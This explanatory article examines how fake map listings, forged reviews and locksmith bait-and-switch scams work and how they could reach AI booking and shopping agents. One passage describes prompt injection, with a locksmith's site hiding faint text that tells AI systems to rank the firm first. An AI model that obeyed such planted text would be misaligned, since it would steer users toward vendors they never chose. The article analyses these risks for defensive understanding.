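# Fake business listings and search manipulation as attacks on AI booking and shopping agents

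## How people and AI agents find and hire a business

Fraudsters used fake business listings and search manipulation to win customers by deceit long before AI agents began doing some of people's searching. A listing is a business's entry on a map or local search service, with its name, address, phone number, category and reviews. A fake listing misstates who the business is, where it is, or who controls the entry. Search manipulation means creating false signals, such as forged reviews, so that a search engine or an AI system shows or prefers a result it otherwise would not. A booking agent is an AI system that finds a service provider for a user and contacts or books it. A shopping agent finds goods and recommends or buys them. These agents use much the same maps, reviews and web pages as people do, so the old frauds could plausibly reach their users too. How easily that happens depends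 a good deal on which parts of the job the agent does.

A tenant who is locked out at midnight might ask the assistant on her phone to find a locksmith who can come now. Hiring one involves six steps. First, some company must already hold an index of locksmiths. Software then draws a candidate set from that index, meaning the few vendors that she or the agent will choose among. The remaining steps are the choice, contact with the chosen firm, payment, and the work itself. At each step, someone relies on information supplied by someone else, so the source of that information matters.

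### The index and the candidate set

An index is a search company's stored and sorted copy of what it has collected, and it exists long before the tenant asks for anything. A web index holds pages that automated programs have fetched, while an index of local businesses holds listings, which Google calls Business Profiles.

The owner of a business can write and maintain its listing, but Google also takes details from websites and data suppliers, and it lets members of the public add a missing business or correct an existing entry. Over 500 million people contribute to Google Maps, according to *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026). Daniel, who runs Google Maps, also announced that users in the US could propose edits in conversation. A user uploads a photo of a shop sign, the software reads the new opening hours from it, and the user confirms the edit to submit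 it. Google's automated systems review suggested edits for accuracy and reject those that break its policies.

An owner can also go through verification, in which a platform checks that a business exists, is where it claims to be, and controls its listing. Google says on its help page about local ranking that verification establishes that a person is authorised to represent the business. It does not establish whether a locksmith, for example, is competent or charges what he quotes.

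A large city may have hundreds of locksmiths in the index, and nobody at midnight is going to read about all of them. Something has to cut the list down. On the same help page, Google names three main factors that order local results:

- Relevance is how well a listing matches the search. The business supplies most of what counts here, by filling in its category, services and opening hours.
- Distance is how far the business is from the customer. Google takes the customer's position from her phone if she shares it, and otherwise estimates it. The other end of the measurement is the address in the listing.
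- Prominence is how well known the business is. Google counts, among other things, how many websites link to it and how many reviews it has, and positive ratings help.

Google's help pages advise owners to build prominence through reviews and mentions across the web. A good part of the ranking therefore depends on what strangers have written, and Google has to work out which of them were customers. Among the inputs Google names, the tenant's own location is about the only one that neither the business nor an outsider could have faked. Google keeps the details of the algorithm confidential, partly because inputs can be faked, so it may well use other checks besides the three factors.

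Verified firms are more likely to appear in Google's results, though Google warns owners that verification does not guarantee a place. Firms cannot pay for a better rank, but they can buy advertisements, which someone in a hurry may mistake for ordinary results. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, noted that Google already sells promoted pins and search ads in Maps. When Google launched Ask Maps, the conversational assistant inside Google Maps, its executives declined to tell the Associated Press whether businesses could one day pay to improve their chances of being recommended there.

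### How a language model chooses

If the tenant searched for herself, she would probably glance at the top few names, compare star ratings and ring one. When she delegates the choice, a language model compares the businesses instead. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on all the text so far. On its own, it can draw only on its training data, which will include little or nothing about a two-person locksmith firm across town, and nothing about who is free tonight.

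So developers connect the model to search. In this process, usually called retrieval, the model generally starts by turning the request into one or more search queries. An ordinary program runs the queries and places the results, such as listings, web pages and excerpts from reviews, alongside the user's request and the developer's standing instructions. The model then writes an answer from all of this text, often with links to the pages it used. If the first results contain too little information, it may search again.

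An AI agent can read far more than a person would before choosing a business. *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* (Stein, 2025) describes a Google tool called Deep Search that issues hundreds of searches to produce one report. More reading should help when the sources are independent, because a false claim in one will conflict with true claims in others. It helps much less when one fraudster wrote several of the sources, and the model cannot visit the shop to check.

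Retrieval also creates a weakness that human readers do not have. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the retrieved pages all reach the model as text. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give outside text less authority, but this behavior is learned and sometimes fails. Prompt injection exploits this weakness through text in a page or message that the model treats as an instruction, although its user did not write it. For instance, a locksmith's website might include an instruction for AI systems to put the firm first, in lettering too faint for visitors to notice.

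An injected instruction works differently from a false claim. A website that falsely advertises a licensed locksmith ten minutes away can mislead both the tenant and the model, since both take the claim as fact. An injected instruction need not contain any claim about locksmiths. It succeeds when the model mistakes a stranger's text for an order. A developer could fix that problem entirely, and the model could still believe the false advertisement.

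### Contact, payment and the work itself

After choosing a firm, the tenant or her agent has to contact it, using a phone number or web link from the listing or from a page the search turned up. Whoever last edited that listing or wrote that page decided where the number or link leads. Contact can therefore fail even when the choice is good. The tenant or her agent might pick a real, well-regarded company and still reach somebody else because the number beside its name isn't the company's.

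During the call, the firm quotes the tenant a price and an arrival time, neither of which anyone has checked. She tells the firm her address and that she is stuck outside, which gives it some idea of how hard she is likely to bargain.

For a payment, the vendor supplies the amount and the receiving account, and the customer authorises it. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a checkout scheme that ties these together. VentureBeat reported that each payment token worked only for a specific merchant and amount and needed the user's permission. This makes it harder for a third party to divert or inflate the charge, but it doesn't establish whether the merchant deserves the money.

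Customers usually pay a locksmith at the door, after the work or during a dispute about it. Online shoppers normally pay before the seller has sent anything. A trader who collects payment at the door can therefore depart from a quoted price much more easily than an online shop can depart from the price at checkout.

The last step is the job itself. The locksmith arrives, opens the lock or drills it out, and tells the customer what she owes. This is the first time anyone on the customer's side sees the business in person. No assistant on the market takes part in this step, except to answer questions on her phone. Afterwards she may write a review, which goes into the index for the next customer.

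### Four degrees of delegation

AI products vary a lot in how much of this they do for the user, but companies tend to call all of it "agentic". It helps to separate four levels. A system may recommend vendors and leave the rest to the user. It may gather quotes, also contacting vendors for prices and free times before the user picks one. It may book, committing the user to an appointment or an order. Or it may pay. At each level, the user sees less of the information the system works from, and sees it later.

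The AI tools with the largest audiences are those that recommend businesses. Google's *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026) reported that AI Mode, its conversational version of Search, had more than one billion monthly users a year after its debut. ARY News' *Google wants its search bar to act on your behalf with AI* (2026), carrying an AFP report, treated that figure as Google's claim. The Gemini app, Google's general assistant, also passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Alphabet results reported in October in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Ask Maps launched in the US and India on March 12, 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out "Ask Maps" in Google Maps* (2026). By November it covered more than 200 countries and territories. These totals don't show how many people ask for a tradesman,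 and most users surely ask for other things. But if even a small fraction do, AI models are involved in a large number of hiring choices.

Google reached the second degree in July 2025, when Stein announced that Search would phone local businesses, such as pet groomers and dry cleaners, to collect prices and availability for users across the US. In May 2026 Google extended this to home repair, beauty and pet care, with a rollout to everyone in the US that summer. Home repair is the category closest to our tenant's problem, though the announcement does not mention locksmiths. For other local services, such as hiring a karaoke room, Search gathers prices and free slots, then gives the user a link to finish booking with a provider. PPC Land, which covers online marketing, pointed out that Google's system sends people to partner booking platforms and does not complete the transaction itself.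 *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search* (Clemence, 2026) announced a similar restaurant booking feature in April, which is closer to gathering quotes than to booking, despite its name.

Ask Maps is harder to classify. On November 16, 2026, it gained appointment features for beauty, pet care, auto repair and home repair, in the US only. *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (Holt, 2026) and *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) both put it in the third degree. Google's own announcement, *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026), used more cautious wording, promising help to "find local appointments". *Google Maps Adds AI Trip Itineraries and Appointment Booking for the Holidays* (Newsroom America, 2026), which closely follows the company's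 announcement, gives the example of a request for a 4 p.m. nail appointment that returns open slots at nearby salons. A cautious reading is that Ask Maps finds the slot and makes calls, but the user may still have to book it. Food orders work similarly, in that Ask Maps fills the cart and the user reviews it and completes the purchase.

Two products, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, clearly make bookings. In September 2026 Google began testing a feature on its Pixel 11 phones in which Gemini calls a business to place an order, make a reservation or schedule an appointment. The user can read a live transcript and take over the call, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, relayed a report that contractors had quietly placed some of Muse's calls. By November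 12 Muse could schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold for paying subscribers, according to Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*.

Muse can also shop, and Meta presented it that way from the start, as *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (Bell, 2026) reported on September 8. But the clearest case of the fourth degree is OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), they launched in September for Pro subscribers only. On December 2 they became available worldwide on the $20-a-month Plus plan, which costs a fifth of Pro's starting price. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as hunting for a better internet deal or watching several websites for a suitable apartment, and both mostly involve reading offers that strangers have posted. In the US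 a Dot can also check out through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, though *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) noted that the user still approves every purchase.

That approval does protect against an agent accidentally buying the wrong thing. It is probably weaker against fraud than it sounds, because the user is approving a vendor's name and a price that reached her through the index, the candidate set and the model's choice. A listing that was false at the start will look no different on the approval screen.

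## What a fake business listing is and how common they are

Some fake listings are easy to recognise by visiting the address. In May 2026 the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a home repair firm near Chicago. Their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the firm invented thousands of local companies and gave them addresses near its intended customers, including a donut shop in Texas for an electrician and the fountain in an Illinois town square for a heating company. The Department of Justice put the total at over 15,000 fake profiles on Google Search and Maps. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency that investigated the firm, lists the case as pending.

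Most fakes are harder to classify than a fountain, and every estimate of how common they are depends on where the line falls.

### Hard cases

A locksmith who works out of a van can have a genuine listing without having a shop. Aaron Hall's *Google Maps Fake Listings & Reviews Lawsuit* reproduces a 2023 complaint in which Google quotes its rule that a business must meet customers in person during its stated hours. The locksmith does this when she goes to customers' homes. Google may also let firms that serve an area, and have no single premises, verify themselves by phone or video call. Her listing becomes fake if she invents a shop. In MarTech's *Millions of fake Google Maps listings hurt real business and consumers*, the consultant Chris Silver Smith argued that Google's ranking gives too much weight to physical premises, which encourages trades that don't need premises to make some up.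 A competent plumber might do this, and his listing would still be fake because it would mislead customers who chose him for being nearby, but he would do far less harm than a gang that overcharges people.

A rented mailbox is a real address, but a listing that presents it as the firm's premises is fake. Sharing an address proves little by itself, since one office building may hold dozens of lawyers and accountants. Virtual offices, which rent out an address and perhaps a meeting room, are harder to judge. Hawkins's *Is Google really keeping fake listings off Google Maps?* describes a law firm with two lawyers and more than 20 listings at such addresses, some of them a plane ride apart and all showing regular business hours. The firm and its lawyers are real, but most of the listings are fake because two people can't staff 20 offices. Google's reviewers looked at the case and left every listing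 up, so Google's own count of fake listings would miss them.

Lead generation means collecting customers' enquiries and selling them to whoever will do the work. Premium Home Service did something similar. The two governments say it took the customer's fee and then looked for an independent contractor to do the job. Sometimes a real worker turned up, but the listing was still fake because the customer had chosen a nearby firm with a name and a track record, and no such firm existed. Google bars lead-generation companies from having profiles, which is stricter than the definition used here. A company that openly advertised itself as a referral service, under its own name and address, would break Google's rule without running a fake listing.

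A hijacked listing may still show the business's true name, address and history, but someone else controls the entry and has usually changed where its phone number or link leads.

According to Hawkins, some marketing companies take ownership of a restaurant's listing without the owner's consent, copy its website, add an ordering link, and charge the owner for each order. Diners still get the meal they ordered from the restaurant they chose, and the restaurant owner is the one who loses money. The listing is fake because it misstates who controls it. Fakes of this kind have a large effect on the statistics.

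Real firms at real addresses commonly add search terms such as "personal injury lawyer" to their names on Google to rank higher, which breaks Google's rule that the name should match the storefront. MarTech cites an experiment by the marketer Joe Youngblood in which this raised a location by at least 9.53 ranking positions on average. The practice is search manipulation, but it falls mostly outside the definition of a fake listing because the business is who and where it appears to be. The same is true of forged reviews of a real firm.

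### Google's suspended listings, 2014 to 2015

Most of what is known about the scale of the problem comes from one study, *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017), which used Google's internal records. Huang was a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, and four of the seven authors were Google employees.

The researchers obtained a snapshot, dated January 7, 2016, of every listing that people had registered through Google's tool for business owners and that had appeared on Maps between June 1, 2014 and September 30, 2015. For each listing, they had the address, phone number, category, verification method, edit history, and number of appearances in search results. They had no independent record of which businesses were genuine, so they relied on Google's own suspensions. They counted a listing as abusive if Google had ever suspended it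 for deceptive, misleading or harmful content, and counted every other active listing as legitimate.

Over 100,000 listings were classified as abusive, though Google kept the exact number confidential. Fraudsters added tens of thousands a month, with a peak in June 2015, and the median listing lasted 8.6 days before suspension. These figures exclude the 84.7% of abusive registrations that Google stopped before they reached Maps.

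Locksmiths made up 25.7% of the abusive listings worldwide, and plumbers, electricians and other contractors another 14.6%. Trades like these suit this kind of fraud because they travel to their customers, who have no need to visit the listed address. Restaurants and hotels together accounted for 12.7%. More than half of the listings had US addresses, and 43.9% of those were for locksmiths. Six states had 54.0% of the US abusive listings but only 39.9% of the country's population. India had 17.5% of the worldwide total, but hardly any of its listings were for locksmiths.

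### How fraudsters got past the postcard

Google's main defence at the time was to mail a postcard with a code to the address on a new listing. The owner then typed the code into a web form. In principle this tied each listing to a real place, since someone had to be there to collect the mail.

In practice, verification by mail showed only that someone could receive post at the listed address. Huang and colleagues found that 25.0% of the abusive US listings verified by mail used an address shared by at least ten listings, compared with 1.0% of active listings. Mailboxes at UPS stores, a chain of parcel shops, accounted for much of this sharing. Fraudsters may also have paid people to receive the verification postcards at home. The researchers found advertisements for such work but could not tell how common it was.

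The second weakness was that Google checked an address once and then allowed changes. Of the abusive listings, 67.0% moved to a different postal code after verification, compared with 9.0% of active ones. Among abusive locksmiths the figure was 80.4%. One of them collected its verification postcard at a UPS store in White Plains, New York, and then appeared on the map in Yadkinville, North Carolina. Google has since closed the gap in its address-correction rules that allowed this. Another 10.0% of abusive listings switched to an unrelated trade, and about three-quarters of those became locksmiths. Presumably their creators expected a new restaurant, for example, to attract less suspicion than a new locksmith.

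The fraudster needed a different approach for restaurants and hotels because he wanted to keep the true address. He would claim the listing online, wait for the postcard with the code to reach the business, then phone and persuade an employee to read the code out.

This account covers only part of the problem. Roughly half of all the abusive listings were verified by mail, and the researchers examined only the US addresses. They left out older and special-request methods, which accounted for more than a third of abusive listings.

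### Who saw the fakes

A fake that nobody sees does no damage, so Huang and colleagues also looked at impressions. An impression is one appearance of a listing in somebody's search results. They defined three measures, each calculated separately for every category of business:

- *Abuse likelihood* is the number of abusive listings live on a given day divided by all listings live that day, averaged over the study period. It approximates the chance of meeting a fake if Google picked listings at random.
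- *Category impressions* is the number of impressions that abusive listings received divided by the impressions of all listings in the category. It takes account of Google's ranking, so it comes closer to what users really saw.
- *Aggregate impressions* is the number of impressions that the category's abusive listings received divided by the impressions of abusive listings in every category. It measures where the views of fakes were concentrated.

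The results for the US look like this:

| Category | Abuse likelihood | Category impressions | Aggregate impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmiths | 42.7% | 11.1% | 1.7% |
| Other contractors | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Food | 0.3% | 1.1% | 47.1% |
| Hotels | 0.4% | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| All categories | 0.4% | 0.5% | 100% |

On an average day, more than two in five locksmith listings were abusive, but they drew only about one in nine locksmith impressions. An abusive listing therefore appeared roughly a sixth as often as a legitimate one. Google's ranking seems to have pushed most abusive listings down, but this protection varied by location. In New York City, 15.6% of locksmith results were abusive, compared with 83.3% in West Harrison, a small place north of the city.

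By contrast, very few restaurant listings were abusive, but those few appeared more often than average, probably because they belonged to real restaurants that people were already looking for. Because so many people look for restaurants, these listings accounted for nearly half of all views of abusive listings. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the diners and hotel guests they studied were harmed, because they reached the business they expected. The total number of views is therefore a poor measure of danger to customers, since most of those views were of listings that led people to the business they expected.

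The gap between 42.7% and 11.1% could matter for an AI agent. A person or agent that considers only the top three locksmiths benefits from the ranking. An agent that gathers fifty locksmiths to compare prices loses some of that benefit, and its candidates will look more like the whole index unless it has another way to filter out fakes. The figures are a decade old and may have changed a lot, but this reasoning doesn't depend on them.

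### The dispute over 0.5%

Grundman and Thomas (2017) gave a more reassuring figure when they announced the results for Google in *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps*, writing that "fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings". They added that Google now caught 85% of fakes before they appeared, and that their number had fallen 70% from its June 2015 peak.

The headline is imprecise even if the study's figures are correct, because the 0.5% is a share of impressions and one search produces several. If every search displayed three listings and no search displayed more than one fake, 1.5% of searches would have included a fake.

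A bigger complaint from critics in the search industry was that the researchers counted only the fakes Google had caught. Mike Blumenthal, a consultant who had followed local search for years, pointed out in *Spam In, Garbage Out* that the fakes Google missed went into the data as legitimate businesses. He compared Google to a policeman who misses some speeders and then announces what percentage of drivers speed. Hawkins made the same objection and applied it to the 85% as well. Because that figure is a share of the fakes Google caught, it doesn't measure what share of all fakes Google catches. She also argued that Google polices locksmiths more harshly than other trades, which would explain some of their prominence in the data.

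Blumenthal overreached when he objected that the researchers had assumed every listing was equally likely to be seen. They made that assumption only for abuse likelihood, and the 0.5% comes from recorded impressions. His main objection stands, and Huang and colleagues had raised it themselves, writing that they could not estimate how many abusive listings Google had overlooked. They also explained why checking a sample wouldn't easily fix this. Street photographs may be out of date, and they don't show whether a particular suite exists. To check a locksmith who listed only a phone number, the researchers would have had to call him, hire him and find out whether he had a licence. Grundman and Thomas left the caveat about overlooked listings out of the announcement.

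Blumenthal offered one clue to how many fake listings Google missed. After Google imposed a stricter check on plumbers in San Diego in November 2016, 89% of their listings disappeared. He assumed, probably too quickly, that most of these were fake, but honest plumbers who hadn't finished the paperwork would have disappeared too. Huang and colleagues had earlier estimated that 0.7% of listings for US contractors other than locksmiths were abusive. The two figures come from different periods and places, but the 0.7% could be close to right for San Diego only if unfinished paperwork explained almost all of the drop.

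In June 2019 the Wall Street Journal published a much larger estimate, that Google Maps carried about 11 million falsely listed businesses on any given day. The Map Room's *Millions of Business Listings on Google Maps Are Fake* (2019) quotes the newspaper as basing this on a survey of online advertising specialists whom Google had identified as skilled at fighting fraud. The figure is therefore an average of expert opinion, or something like it, and not a count. The Journal did check at least one search directly. Of the top 20 results for plumbers in New York City, 13 gave false addresses, according to Fox 5 NY's *Study*. This was one trade in one city, and some of the 13 may have been real plumbers who wanted a better position on the map.

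Google replied that fakes were a small percentage of profiles and that Maps held more than 200 million places. If both numbers were right, about one place in twenty was fake, over ten times the share that Huang and colleagues had measured for the US. MarTech reported that, in the dispute that followed, Blumenthal called the 2017 results "meaningless" and Huang, who had been a paid Google intern during the research, conceded that "all I was doing was eyeballing in a scientific manner".

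The 0.5% figure is best read as a minimum for 2014 and 2015, and the 11 million figure as an informed guess for 2019. The truth may lie anywhere between them, and it surely differs enormously from one trade to another, so a national average is of little use to someone locked out in West Harrison.

### What Google removes now

Google's totals have grown since then. NDTV reported that Google took down more than 3 million fake profiles in 2018, over 90% of them before users could see them. In 2023 it removed or blocked about 12 million, around a million more than the year before, according to CBS News' *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps*. Samantaray (2026) reported in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* that the figure for 2025 was over 13 million and that Google also blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits.

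These numbers show that people keep trying to create fake listings on a huge scale, but not whether fakes are becoming more or less common. Removals rise when fraudsters create more fakes, but also when Google gets better at finding them or broadens its definition of a fake. The 70% fall that Grundman and Thomas reported is also ambiguous, since it could reflect fewer fakes, weaker detection or a narrower definition.

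Google's 13 million is the number of fake listings removed in a year, while the Journal's 11 million is the number live on a single day, so the two can't be compared directly. The number live at any moment equals the number that appear per day multiplied by the average number of days they last. Thirteen million a year is about 36,000 a day. If all of them went live and lasted 8.6 days, some 300,000 would be visible at any moment. If Google stopped 85% before they appeared, the number would be nearer 46,000. These figures are only illustrations, because 8.6 days is an old median and a few long-lived fakes would pull the average well above it. Removal counts also leave out the fakes that Google never finds, which are the ones customers are most likely to encounter.

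Nobody outside Google appears to have published a count of fake listings for 2025 or 2026. An outsider would have to sample listings by trade and city, visit the addresses and call the numbers, which is slow and expensive. The available evidence comes from single cases. A Google search in October 2025 for an electrician in Lockhart, Florida, returned one of the companies that Premium Home Service allegedly made up. The FTC had sent Premium Home Service a formal demand for information 20 months earlier. Google may not have known about the demand, but its own systems had evidently not removed the listing.

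### Google's lawsuits against sellers of fake listings

In June 2023 Google also sued Ethan QiQi Hu, two of his businesses and up to 20 unnamed people in the federal court for Northern California. Google (2023) alleged in its complaint that they had been associated with more than 350 fake profiles since mid-2021. By then Google had added verification by video call, in which an owner could show a Google employee the tools of the trade. Google says the defendants used props on these calls, including the same tool bench for a supposed garage door company in Los Angeles, tree service in Houston and plumber in Davis, all in March 2022. Once a profile was verified, they could sell it or change it to a different kind of business. A supposed reiki practitioner in Davis became a plumber after 22 days.

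The complaint also gives rare information on prices. Hu allegedly offered a profile and website for an invented plumber in Monterey, California, for $1,000, and advertised that it had brought in about 40 calls the month before. The seller had a motive to exaggerate, but if the number is roughly right, one fake listing in a small city was getting more than one call a day. Google says the defendants sold these enquiries to real firms until they found a buyer for the profile.

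Google sued on three grounds. The first was breach of contract, since everyone who opens a Google account accepts terms that forbid false business information. The second was California's unfair competition law, under which Google relied mainly on the fake reviews attached to the profiles. The third was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute, for which Google cited both the reviews and the defendants' promises to clients, such as a guaranteed top position in search. Google asked for damages and a permanent ban on the business. Hwang (2023), Google's head of litigation, wrote in *We're taking legal action to stop fake review scams* that the suit was also meant to make people aware that the company would act against such scams.

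The second case began when a business in Texas told Google that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it on Maps. CBS News reported that Google investigated and removed more than 10,000 illegitimate listings, some invented and some hijacked from real businesses. On March 19, 2025, Google sued Yaniv Asayag, whom Locksmith Ledger's *Is Google Finally Taking Some Action?* (2025) identified as the listed owner of Eagle Locksmith in Maryland. Google accused him of creating fake listings over two years, supporting them with fake reviews, and selling information about the customers who responded. The docket on PacerMonitor (2025) lists the suit as a breach of contract case. Google described him as part of a wider network, so the 10,000 listings should not all be attributed to him. Because the investigation started with an outside complaint, the number suggests that Google's systems can miss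 many illegitimate listings.

Neither case has a publicly reported outcome, so the allegations against Hu and Asayag remain unproven. Law360's *Google LLC v. Hu et al* (2023) lists only the original filing, and PacerMonitor's copy of the Asayag docket stops within days of the complaint. Google did win a default judgment and a permanent injunction in San Jose in August 2025, according to Mealey's *Injunction Issued Against Website User Accused Of Posting Fake Google Reviews* (2025). The order bars the defendant, whom Mealey's summary does not name, from posting reviews on Google's services.

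## How locksmith and repair scams make money

A fake listing makes money only when someone calls the number on it. Hu allegedly asked $1,000 for his listing of an invented plumber, and whether it was worth that depends on how much a fraudster can make from the calls. Locksmith scams usually rely on bait-and-switch, in which the scammer wins a job by quoting a low price, then demands far more once the customer is committed.

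### From the phone call to the bill

A scam operator can appear local by using an internet phone number, which lets them choose the area code and forward calls anywhere. Some providers gave these numbers to anyone who could solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Huang and colleagues found that 90.6% of abusive US locksmith listings used internet numbers, compared with 33.7% of legitimate ones. If two in five locksmith listings were fake, as in that data, a listing with an internet number had roughly a two in three chance of being fake. An internet number is therefore useful evidence, but rejecting every listing that has one would exclude about a third of legitimate locksmiths.

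The call goes to a dispatcher, often in another city. This part of the scheme is older than online maps. The FTC's *Finding a Locksmith* warned phone book readers about distant companies that take names very similar to those of local firms. CBS News reported that a Massachusetts woman called what looked like a local entry in her phone book and reached Dependable Locks, whose call centre was in Clearwater, Florida.

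The dispatcher then quotes a low price, typically £39, £49 or £59 in Britain, according to the *Rogue Scam Locksmith Report* by the Master Locksmiths Association, the largest UK trade body for locksmiths. That price may cover only the visit, which a caller in a hurry can easily miss. A quote only slightly below the market rate can also work as bait. According to *Federal Bust of Dependable Locksmith in Florida* (2009), federal prosecutors alleged that Dependable's managers told dispatchers to quote $54 for opening a car, when the market rate was about $60, and to play down the chance of extra charges. The managers allegedly told technicians to charge up to $179 once the work was done.

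The tradesman who turns up may be a subcontractor who owes the dispatcher a large cut. In September 2026 a court in Regensburg, Germany, convicted a man whose companies had sent tradesmen to emergencies across the country for years. Regensburg Digital's *Bewährung wegen Betrugs* (2026) reported that he took commissions of up to 60%, and that the court thought these alone drove prices up. A locksmith who would otherwise charge £150 has to bill £375 to keep the same amount after a 60% commission. The broker also ranked his tradesmen mainly by how much they had billed. The court found that they received advice such as breaking the lock cylinder to raise the price, or leaving the lights off for another half hour after an easy electrical repair.

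On site, the worker announces that the job is harder than expected. BBC London filmed this with hidden cameras in an empty property, as described by Ure, in *Secret filming catches locksmith charging 10 times quote*. Beforehand, an expert from the trade association opened the door in seconds with one tool and said that any trained locksmith had five ways to do it without damage. By phone, the firm quoted £40 for a simple door opening. Its locksmith arrived, said he would have to drill, and within minutes the bill was £376.80:

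- £40 for the call-out
- £125 for opening the door
- £110 for a new lock and three keys
- £39 for labour
- £62.80 in VAT, the UK sales tax

Drilling the lock added to this bill, because a drilled lock needs replacing. The locksmith later admitted to "miscommunication" but denied a scam, and said the people answering the phone could not know which lock a customer had. This defence has some merit, since a price for an unseen lock is always partly a guess. But an honest locksmith would mention the range of possible prices, and this lock was an easy one.

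The scammer demands the high price last, when the customer can't easily refuse. The same firm quoted £49 to a London couple, both 85. The locksmith drilled the lock, replaced the broken parts, and waited until their grandson had left before saying that the whole lock needed replacing. The husband feared that if they refused, the man would drive off and leave them with a door that wouldn't shut. The invoice was for £2,802, and they paid someone else another £2,244 to replace the damaged door and frame.

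### Why it happens with locks and burst pipes

In Briefly's *The 49 driller killer*, Steffan George, who runs the Master Locksmiths Association, calls hiring a locksmith "a distressed purchase". Someone locked out with a toddler on a cold evening rings whoever comes up first in a search, without comparing sellers and taking time to decide as they could when buying a sofa.

Traders can charge more when the customer can't wait. 羊城晚报's *七旬老人仅穿内裤被锁门外* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a man in his seventies who locked himself out of his Shanghai flat in his underwear, with his phone and keys inside. A neighbour found a locksmith online and agreed on 150 yuan. The locksmith looked at the door, said it would be difficult, and left. About 15 minutes later he came back and asked for 450 yuan. He opened the door with a screwdriver and used no new parts. The firm said the money covered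 two visits, but payment records show that the customer had paid before the second one.

Customers sometimes pay inflated charges even when the job isn't urgent. *'I was intimidated into paying £500 locksmith charge'* (Cham, 2026) describes a student in Glasgow who found his lock broken at 11 p.m. and booked a locksmith for nine the next morning, which left him ten hours to compare firms. When he asked about the price, the firm told him to expect a total of around £100, but the locksmith drilled out the lock and charged £500. The student said it was much harder to say no to someone standing in his home.

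Before the visit, the student could have turned down a high price and called another firm. After the locksmith drilled the lock, refusing meant an argument in his own hallway and perhaps a second call-out to fit a new one. A trader can charge up to the amount a customer would pay to avoid all that, and drilling the lock raises that amount.

Customers also can't judge the work. Few people know whether a lock needs drilling, and drilling destroys the evidence. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take the seller's word for what they needed even after paying. Much the same is true of fuse box and boiler repairs. Restaurants are different because diners see the menu first, can taste the result, and come back. Hardly anybody needs an emergency locksmith often enough to punish a bad one by going elsewhere next time.

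### What is and isn't bait-and-switch

Some of the practices that customers complain about together are quite different, and some are easier for a buyer to spot before the visit than others.

A high price is not a scam if the trader discloses it, because the buyer then knows the price and can go elsewhere. The Daily Dot's *Locksmith's Rush Fee Sparks Debate After Customer Declines* (2026) describes a video in which a locksmith explained his surcharge for fast service to a customer who wanted a discount. Nobody had misled her, and she declined. Fiona Richardson, chief officer of the consumer protection body Trading Standards Scotland, told Cham that businesses may set their own prices but should make them clear before starting work.

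A locksmith who works without a required licence may still charge a fair price. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *Locksmith Scams* explains that every individual locksmith in the state must be registered, so an unregistered one breaks the law even if he charges what he quoted. Callers there can look up a technician before the visit if the dispatcher gives them his name, but Britain has no locksmith licence to check. Registration also doesn't guarantee a fair price. The Shanghai firm was on the police register, which controls who may open locks but not what they charge.

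Google accused Asayag of using fake listings for lead generation, in which a broker sells customers' enquiries to tradespeople. The customer may get a fair price from a competent tradesperson and never learn that anyone sold her enquiry. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Out-of-State Companies Posing as Local Locksmiths* advises callers to ask for the firm's name and location, and to be wary of anyone who answers with just "locksmith". Callers may not get a straight answer, though. The Regensburg broker's staff did not openly tell callers that they only passed on jobs, and brought it up when customers complained.

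Sometimes the trader takes the money and does nothing. Cavaglieri, in *'Help! Rogue traders conned £6k out of me and vanished'*, describes a woman who paid £6,250 to roofers with apparent five-star reviews and a "Google Guarantee" badge. They disappeared without doing the work. This scam suits trades that ask for large deposits, but it would be hard for a locksmith, whom customers usually pay at the door. It can also look like ordinary lateness for months. Avon and Somerset Police (2025) reported the sentencing of a builder who had used new customers' payments to fund jobs that earlier customers had already paid for. There is little to detect before the visit except the request for money up front.

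Bait-and-switch is only slightly easier to spot. An advertised price of £39 is a warning sign, but Dependable's $54 quote was close to the market rate and would not have raised suspicion. A better test is to ask for the full cost, including parts, and see whether the dispatcher will commit to it. *Locksmith scams*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, suggests sending a picture of the job first, so that nobody can later claim not to have known the type of lock. Neither step catches a dispatcher who is willing to lie about the total.

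### Prosecutions and complaints

Criminal courts struggle with these cases because charging high prices is legal. The Regensburg trial took 56 days of hearings. Some witnesses failed to appear and others had forgotten the details. The judges had no statistics on what local tradesmen normally charge, so they had to bring in an expert. They relied on a 2020 decision by Germany's highest criminal court, which held that a tradesman who has agreed no price in advance implicitly declares, by presenting his invoice, that he is charging the usual local rate. A false declaration can be fraud, but only when the bill approaches double that rate.

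Prosecutors wanted the threshold for fraud set at 80% above the usual price, but the court set it at 100%. By that standard, a locksmith can bill €290 for a €150 job without committing this kind of fraud, so an operator who understands the threshold could make a good living by charging just under it. The judges found eight of the 212 cases in the original charges to be criminal. They gave the broker a suspended sentence of 16 months, and he announced an appeal.

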